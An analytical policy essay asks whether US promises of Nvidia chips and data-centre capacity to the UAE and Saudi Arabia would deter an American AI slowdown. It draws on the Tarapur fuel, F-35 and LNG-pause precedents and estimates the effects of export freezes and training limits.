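The UAE's cooperation with the American military recovered, although the F-35 sale did not. In April 2024 the UAE sent defence officials to both Beijing and Washington within a few weeks, according to *Emirati F-35 prospects languish amid high-stakes Chinese, US courting* (Gosselin-Malo, 2024). Five months later Biden named the UAE a Major Defense Partner. By 2026 its air force was bombing Iran in coordination with the American air force.

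In July 2026 the UAE's deal to buy F-35s had been frozen for about five years, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Newsbeast's *Η Τουρκία διαπραγματεύεται τη μεταφορά των S-400 στα Ηνωμένα Αραβικά Εμιράτα*. Two months later the US government told Congress that it planned to sell up to 48 F-35s to Saudi Arabia for about $24.3 billion. The Indian Express' *$24 billion deal* notes that this would make Saudi Arabia the first Arab country to fly the jet. The UAE would presumably resent that, having reached its own agreement almost six years earlier.

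This history suggests that one disappointment over American technology need not wreck the whole relationship, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The UAE needed American help against Iran throughout, so it would have had strong reasons to stay close even if it had felt badly cheated. Under the original plan, the first F-35s were also not due until 2027, and the Emirati air force could keep flying its American F-16s in the meantime. By contrast, if chips stopped arriving for data centers that Khazna had already built, the loss would be immediate and expensive.

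The Emiratis may also have learned from the F-35 episode what Washington wanted. G42 later broke with Huawei and accepted oversight, concessions much like those that had caused trouble over the jets. Having made them, the UAE might be less forgiving if Washington withheld the chips anyway.

### The 2024 pause on gas exports

The Biden administration interrupted gas approvals much more gently. In March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Biden and the European Commission had issued a joint statement on liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled into a liquid for shipping. The United States said it would strive, with other countries, to secure at least 15 billion cubic metres of additional LNG for Europe that year, with increases to follow. The Commission said it would work towards demand for about 50 billion cubic metres a year of additional American gas until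 at least 2030.

Like the Gulf AI framework, this was a political statement without a guarantee. Private companies own the gas and the terminals, and under the Natural Gas Act they need the Energy Department's permission to export. The department approves exports almost automatically to countries that have a suitable free-trade agreement with the United States. The EU and Japan have no such agreement, so the department can refuse exports to them if it finds that those exports would be against the public interest.

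On January 26, 2024, the administration stopped deciding applications for exports to countries without such an agreement. It wanted to update its studies of how more exports would affect the climate, American energy prices and energy security. Terminals that already had permits could keep exporting, and companies could keep building approved terminals. The department also made an exception for immediate national security emergencies. By its figures, it had already approved exports of 48 billion cubic feet a day, more than three times the roughly 14 billion that operating terminals could export.

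Foreign buyers had little warning of the pause, but they stood to lose little at first. The European Commission said that it would not affect the EU's supplies in the short to medium term. Eurogas, the trade association for European gas companies, was more worried and warned that without new American capacity the world's gas supply could stay tight for longer. Japan's industry minister, Ken Saito, was concerned that new projects would start late, and said the government would act to keep supplies stable.

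Some buyers had a more specific grievance. Japan's largest power producer, JERA, and the German state-owned company SEFE had signed 20-year contracts for gas from CP2, a planned terminal in Louisiana that still needed its export permit. The Japanese and German governments do not appear to have called the pause a broken promise.

American opponents did more than foreign ones to end the pause. Louisiana and 15 other states sued, and on July 1, 2024, a federal judge in Louisiana blocked the pause while the case continued. The department appealed and approved few exports in the following months. On his first day back in office, Trump ordered the department to resume ordinary reviews, and it did so on January 21, 2025, just under a year after the pause began.

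American states challenged the gas pause under the Administrative Procedure Act, which is little help against the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), so they would find it harder to stop a pause on chip exports. They could more easily use this kind of lawsuit to challenge a pause on data center permits inside the United States.

The pause seems to have done little lasting harm abroad. In June 2025 JERA announced agreements for up to 5.5 million tonnes a year of American LNG, and in July the EU said it intended to buy $750 billion of American energy over three years. These announcements suggest that the pause had not frightened buyers away from long contracts, though they do not prove that JERA and the EU trusted Washington, since both were under pressure from Trump's tariffs.

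### Comparing the cases

| Feature | Fuel for Tarapur | F-35s for the UAE | LNG for Europe and Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding form | Binding agreement for 30 years | Signed sales letters that Washington could cancel | Political statement to the EU; private contracts |
| Existing or new supply | Existing commitment | Signed order, nothing delivered | New approvals only |
| Notice | 18 to 24 months | No fixed date; months of talks | Almost none |
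| Stated reason | Spread of nuclear weapons | Protecting technology from China | Climate, American prices and energy security |
| Another supplier | None under the agreement until France in 1982 | French jets, but without stealth | Other exporters and approved US terminals |
| Charge of breach | Yes, in India | None found in public | None found from governments |

The United States was accused of breach where it had a binding duty, changed the terms of supply it had already promised, and had required the partner to buy only from it. Long notice did not prevent the accusation, since India had the most warning of any of these buyers. The gas buyers had almost none, but they could see that their existing supplies were safe.

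The complaints match Washington's stated reasons less closely. India and the UAE both faced demands about their own conduct, but people spoke of a breach only in India. The gas pause is the closest to an AI slowdown in this respect, because Europe and Japan had done nothing to provoke it. Their calm reaction is encouraging for a president who wants to limit AI for general safety reasons, as long as he also spares existing permits, as the gas pause did.

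The Gulf chip agreements share features with all of these cases. From the published record, they appear no more binding than the statement on gas. The UAE's dependence on Nvidia for training large models is more like India's dependence on American uranium. A pause on new approvals would probably resemble the gas case. If Washington instead cut off chips for finished data centers, the Emiratis could make much the same complaint as the Indian editorial writer, even without a binding agreement to cite.

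Three chosen cases cannot establish a rule. Tarapur had both the strongest legal promise and the fewest alternatives, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more. Adding another case could also change the conclusion. In the summer of 1973, Richard Nixon's administration, worried about food prices, briefly banned soybean exports and then let exporters deliver only half of the soybeans already under contract. Japan bought nearly all its soybeans from the United States and had no agreement like India's. The controls lasted only a few months, but Japan went on to help finance soybean farming in Brazil, which now exports more soybeans than the United States.

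## What a US slowdown of AI would interrupt in the Gulf

The effect of a slowdown on the Gulf states would depend on what the US chose to slow. A ban on chip exports would feel to them like the soybean embargo, because it would leave data centers in Abu Dhabi half empty. A limit on training the largest models could feel more like the gas pause, since it would not necessarily delay chip deliveries.

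### The argument in four steps

The argument that the Gulf agreements would deter a slowdown goes like this:

1. The United States promised the UAE and Saudi Arabia computing capacity.
2. A slowdown would cut off that capacity.
3. The two governments would see this as a broken promise.
4. American officials would foresee the accusation and hold back from slowing AI down.

Nobody appears to have published this argument or a rebuttal of it. Writers on the Gulf deals have mostly worried about the reverse problem, that Washington might not keep enough influence over its partners. CSET, the Georgetown center that published Chavez's study, warned that without "sustained U.S. leverage" the projects could become American in name only.

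The published promises are loose, but Emirati officials could still feel betrayed if chip shipments stopped. It is easier to test whether a slowdown would stop them, because American politicians and AI companies proposed several ways of slowing AI in 2026. The table shows what each would probably do if Washington adopted it alone.

| Kind of slowdown | Chips on order for the Gulf | Chips already installed | OpenAI's use of Stargate UAE |
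|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on large training runs | Keep arriving | Keep running | Can serve users, but not train above the limit if the law follows US companies abroad |
| Delayed release of new models | Keep arriving | Keep running existing models | Offers new models later |
| Halt to new US data centers | Keep arriving, perhaps faster | Keep running | Becomes more useful to OpenAI |
| Freeze on chip exports | Stop, unless Washington spares them | Keep running, without replacements | Limited to the chips already there |
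| Limit agreed with China | Depends on the terms | May face inspection | Probably the same limit as in the US |

Only the export freeze is sure to stop chips on order.

### Limits on training and release

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a pause on AI training in their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the pause would halt development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and the bill would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could disempower humanity. The bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress.

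A pause like this would bind the companies that develop frontier models. Nvidia could keep shipping chips to Core42, and Core42 could keep running existing models for Emirati ministries. But according to the sponsors' press release, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the bill would also make it American policy to pursue "policies such as export controls" to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. A president who disliked the Gulf deals could use that provision to justify a freeze, while one who liked them could probably satisfy it by getting the UAE to accept the same limit on training.

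A training pause might help Gulf buyers get chips. American AI companies would have spare computing capacity and might buy fewer new chips, which would leave Nvidia with more to sell to Core42 and Humain. Gulf data centers would then be short of tenants. If OpenAI could serve more of its users from idle training clusters in Texas, it would have less reason to rent another few hundred megawatts in Abu Dhabi. The UAE would lose income, though the US government never promised to provide it with customers.

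Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed something milder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote, "Pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress." He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so. At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he set out principles for legislation and again called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

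Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a slowdown plan under which the government could block models that failed independent safety tests. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic had already delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Some safety experts thought the plan was too weak to stop the most dangerous advances.

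None of these measures would withhold chips from the Gulf. The longest wait Amodei suggested would apply to AI companies' internal research rather than to their customers. It is also about half as long as G42 waited after Trump's visit for permission to buy its own Nvidia chips.

Gulf customers would notice if the US government blocked or delayed a new model. On November 2, 2026, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, ADNOC, announced a multi-year partnership with OpenAI and G42. According to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ADNOC plans to coordinate production and sales on OpenAI's Frontier platform and expects to prepare comprehensive plans in hours instead of months. If Washington held back OpenAI's next model, ADNOC could keep using the current one, and American oil companies would also have to wait for the new one.

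The complaint would be much stronger if American customers got the new model first. The White House told the Saudis that their agreement gave them access to "world-leading American systems", and a Saudi company limited to last year's model could quote that phrase. If a rule kept the newest models' weights in the United States, OpenAI could run only older models at Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, although its Emirati customers might still reach the newest ones over the internet.

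OpenAI would have its own reasons to object to discrimination against Gulf customers. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, relays reports that funds in the region were discussing a share in a possible $20 billion to $30 billion financing round. A company raising money from Abu Dhabi would probably pass Emirati complaints on to Washington.

### The bill that would stop both construction and exports

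In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill that goes much further on hardware. It is the clearest 2026 example of a slowdown that would cut off the Gulf's supply of hardware, though it was unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers in the United States. The halt would last until Congress passed laws that required federal approval of AI products before release, protected workers from job losses, and set environmental and labor standards for data centers.

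If Congress stopped there, the Gulf might gain. Chips meant for new buildings in Virginia or Texas would have to go elsewhere, and Abu Dhabi would have room for them and could get them without a licence. But the UAE could not keep its promise of matching data centers in the US, since even Core42's expansion in New York would have to stop.

The bill would close this outlet by ordering the commerce secretary to prohibit exports of chips and servers for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. The ban also covers resale between foreign countries and transfers within a country. It has no exemption for American companies abroad, no grace period and no protection for existing orders. The bill would override the licence-free access that BIS granted in July, because an act of Congress takes precedence over a regulation.

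Chips already in Abu Dhabi could keep running under the bill. But Core42 could not import replacements for failed chips, or transfer a server to another Emirati company for use in an AI data center.

The Gulf states would find it hard to pass comparable laws. The bill's standards include union jobs and a right for affected communities to reject a data center, and the UAE does not permit trade unions. The commerce secretary would have some discretion over what counts as "comparable", however. On a generous reading, the UAE could even qualify before the United States did, because its rulers can issue a law by decree faster than Congress can pass one. Nvidia could then ship to Abu Dhabi while construction in Virginia remained illegal, which the bill's sponsors presumably do not want.

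### A six-month export freeze in numbers

A president could order an export freeze without this bill, since BIS can withdraw its permissions. The largest plausible effect on the UAE follows from the 500,000 chips a year in the leaked draft of May 2025. Neither government ever officially published that ceiling. Assuming that the UAE would otherwise have bought chips at the full rate, and that each server of 72 chips draws 140 kW, a six-month freeze would withhold:

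- 500,000 chips a year × 0.5 years = 250,000 chips
- 250,000 chips ÷ 72 per server ≈ 3,470 servers
- 3,470 servers × 140 kW ≈ 490 MW

That is almost half of Stargate UAE's full size. Pausing only training for the same six months would withhold no chips.

American companies would bear most of the loss, because the draft allotted them four-fifths of the chips. The freeze would keep 200,000 chips from companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. G42 would lose 50,000 chips, which would draw about 97 MW.

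The total is smaller under the developers' schedule. G42 expected to complete Stargate UAE's full gigawatt by late 2028. If the first 200 MW had all its chips by the end of 2026, the developers would need to install chips for another 800 MW over roughly two years, or 200 MW every six months. A six-month freeze would then delay about 103,000 chips. In Saudi Arabia, a freeze from April to September 2027 would delay the two Vera Rubin stages of Humain's plan with Nvidia, about 21,000 chips and 70 MW, if the companies had completed their agreements by then.

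The freeze would delay these chips, not cancel them. If it ended on time, buyers might get a newer generation and recover some of the computing power they had missed. They would still have paid for idle buildings during the freeze, and a freeze planned for six months can last longer. The dispute over India's reactor fuel, for example, lasted years while Indian officials kept hoping for delivery.

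How far construction had progressed would matter as much as the number of chips affected. A freeze would look much worse if it left the first phase of Stargate UAE almost finished but without servers than if it delayed chips for buildings nobody had started.

### A limit agreed with China

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The signatories disagreed about what the tools should be, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

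After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the US and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and, Axios reported, on a dialogue about very advanced AI. Neither government appears to have offered to limit training or chips. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's *Global Times* newspaper attacked Amodei's first essay as an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Amodei thought a global agreement to pause was unlikely, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

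If the United States and China agreed on a limit, each would worry that the other might evade it in a third country. Data centers in the Gulf would be an obvious place to check, because they have American chips and their owners have Chinese business partners. An agreement with China could therefore affect chips already installed, which an export freeze would not. Gulf owners might have to accept inspectors, or report how they use their largest clusters, under terms their governments had not negotiated.

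The Emiratis would probably resent that, but they would have little leverage, because their usual alternative to American technology is Chinese technology, and China would be bound by the same limit. They would also find it harder to blame the United States alone for a policy that China had accepted too.

Amodei's plan raises a different difficulty for the Gulf, because the UAE and Saudi Arabia are absolute monarchies. He wants AI companies in democratic countries to coordinate first, and TechRadar quotes him as wanting to "keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". He has China in mind, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his support for keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from it. But an administration that adopted his plan would also have to decide whether a large cluster owned by Core42 added to the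 democracies' lead or reduced it. That decision would be easier if G42, Core42's parent, became an American company.

### What officials say against a slowdown

Trump rejected a slowdown soon after Amodei proposed one. According to Alberto, Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins". CBS News later quoted him as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The Los Angeles Times reported that the Sanders–Casar bill faced long odds amid competition with China and Trump's resistance to federal oversight.

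The Gulf agreements do not appear among these reasons. This is only weak evidence against the claim that officials hold back for fear of breaking a promise, because no proposal to stop chip exports came close to passing in 2026, and the agreements' defenders did not need to invoke Emirati anger. They might do so if a serious proposal appeared, but that argument would probably come after the race with China and American companies' profits, which matter more to this White House.

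A future president who wanted to slow AI would have to overcome those objections first. The Gulf agreements might then affect which method the president chose. If an adviser could show that a training limit would achieve most of what an export freeze would, the president could choose the limit and avoid a quarrel with Abu Dhabi.

### Whether training would move to the Gulf

If Washington limited AI training in the United States while Nvidia kept shipping chips to Abu Dhabi, developers might move their training there.

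The UAE would have the electricity for data centers. Zanon reports that American developers can wait years for a grid connection, behind about 2,300 GW of other projects. In the UAE, state-backed bodies plan the power plants, the transmission lines and much of the demand together. They are building a solar and battery project to provide 1 GW around the clock from 2027, and a 1 GW gas plant for data centers.

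The first phase of Stargate UAE would also be large enough for serious training. xAI's first large cluster in Memphis started in 2024 with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the first phase in Abu Dhabi should have about as many GB300s, which are much more powerful. American companies have built larger clusters since then, so developers who moved to Abu Dhabi would give up some scale.

They would also take on some physical risk. Zanon notes that an Iranian military video named Stargate as a target in April 2026. In October, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards warned that data centers across the region could be attacked if the war resumed. Spreading out the rest of the campus, as the UAE reportedly plans, would make it harder to destroy. But large training runs work best when the chips are close together, so a dispersed campus would be better suited to answering users' requests than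 to training the next frontier model.

Washington could also extend a limit to the Gulf, most simply by writing the law to bind American companies wherever they operate. OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI could not then avoid the limit by training in Abu Dhabi. A law that regulated only data centers in the United States would still let them do so. The moratorium in the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill is written that way, which is presumably why its sponsors added the export ban.

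Emirati companies are harder for BIS to reach, but it could require a licence for very large training runs, much as its November rule did for data centers that serve Chinese companies. It could also try to restrict American help, for example by forbidding American engineers to help G42 train a model above the limit. The Federal Register text of the July rule mentions similar restrictions that already apply to American support for certain foreign missile work. Congress allows BIS to restrict such help only for listed purposes, mainly weapons and foreign military intelligence, so BIS would have to connect frontier AI with one of them or ask for a new law.

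An American limit would be weakest against a cluster that belongs to the Emirati government and employs no Americans. UAE government agencies have licence-free access to chips with no end date. If they already had several hundred thousand chips, they could defy the limit for years before the hardware became outdated.

This makes the replies about American operators and revocable permission more convincing in 2027 than they will be later. Most of the campus is still unbuilt, American companies would run much of the first phase, and G42 needs BIS to renew its access.

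A president who limited training at home would therefore probably ask the Gulf states to accept the same limit at once. The Emiratis might object that this was a new condition, because the "ironclad" statement of March 2026 mentioned only security compliance. But they would keep their chips, and could use them for almost everything they had publicly said they wanted them for. The UAE might still refuse, since it abandoned the F-35 talks when it found the American conditions too intrusive.

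### Slowing down without breaking the promise

A president could make a slowdown less offensive to the Gulf states, but some of the obvious ways would also make it less effective.

Advance notice of a chip freeze could cause a rush of imports before the freeze began. If the US gave 18 months' notice, the least that India got over its reactor fuel, the UAE could import 750,000 chips in that time at the reported ceiling, enough to use about 1.46 GW. Buyers would have good reason to order early, and the July rule would not stop them. BIS could prevent a rush by holding deliveries to their recent pace until the freeze began. Notice of a training limit carries less risk, although developers might hurry to finish runs already under way.

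Exempting existing supplies worked well in the gas pause, but gas exporters had permits for known quantities. An approved Emirati buyer could order a million chips on the day the first rumor appeared, then claim that they were all existing orders. BIS would need a cut-off date earlier than the announcement and a physical test, such as whether the data center already had power and cooling. Exempting the chips for the first phase of Stargate UAE under that test would allow about 200 MW of new capacity. That seems a reasonable concession to avoid the accusation that Washington had left a finished building without chips.

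The US could probably best answer a charge of betrayal by imposing equal limits at home. The UAE would have an obvious grievance if its data centers stood empty while new ones opened in Texas. A training limit can apply equally to everyone, but an export freeze applies only to foreigners unless Washington also stops American companies from installing new chips at home, which would be very expensive and unpopular. A president who chose an export freeze would therefore have to offend either the Gulf states or most of the American technology industry.

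Consulting Gulf governments would require less of Washington. It could discuss a training limit in its existing working group with the UAE before announcing one. It would have to reveal less about an export freeze beforehand, because buyers would rush to get chips before the freeze took effect. It could also offer Abu Dhabi and Riyadh a channel for AI incidents like the one it has agreed on with Beijing. Emirati officials would find it easier to believe that a slowdown was about safety if they had heard about the dangerous incident that prompted it when China did.

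The best opportunity may come in April 2027, when G42's and Core42's access expires unless BIS renews it. As a condition of renewal, BIS could require the two companies to observe any training limit that applies to American companies. It could also state that deliveries may pause if the United States restricts chip supply generally for safety reasons, so that G42 would have accepted such a pause in advance.

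Such a clause would not cover the eight American companies or the UAE's government agencies, whose permissions have no renewal date, so BIS would have to amend those permissions separately. For Saudi Arabia, BIS could put similar terms into Humain's next licence.

The Trump administration is unlikely to write a clause about slowing AI, but it might accept one requiring G42 to follow the same rules as American companies. G42 might want that too, because Washington could promise in return not to treat it worse than those companies. If BIS instead makes G42's access permanent without such terms, a later president who wanted to limit it would be taking away access granted with no conditions on training and no end date.
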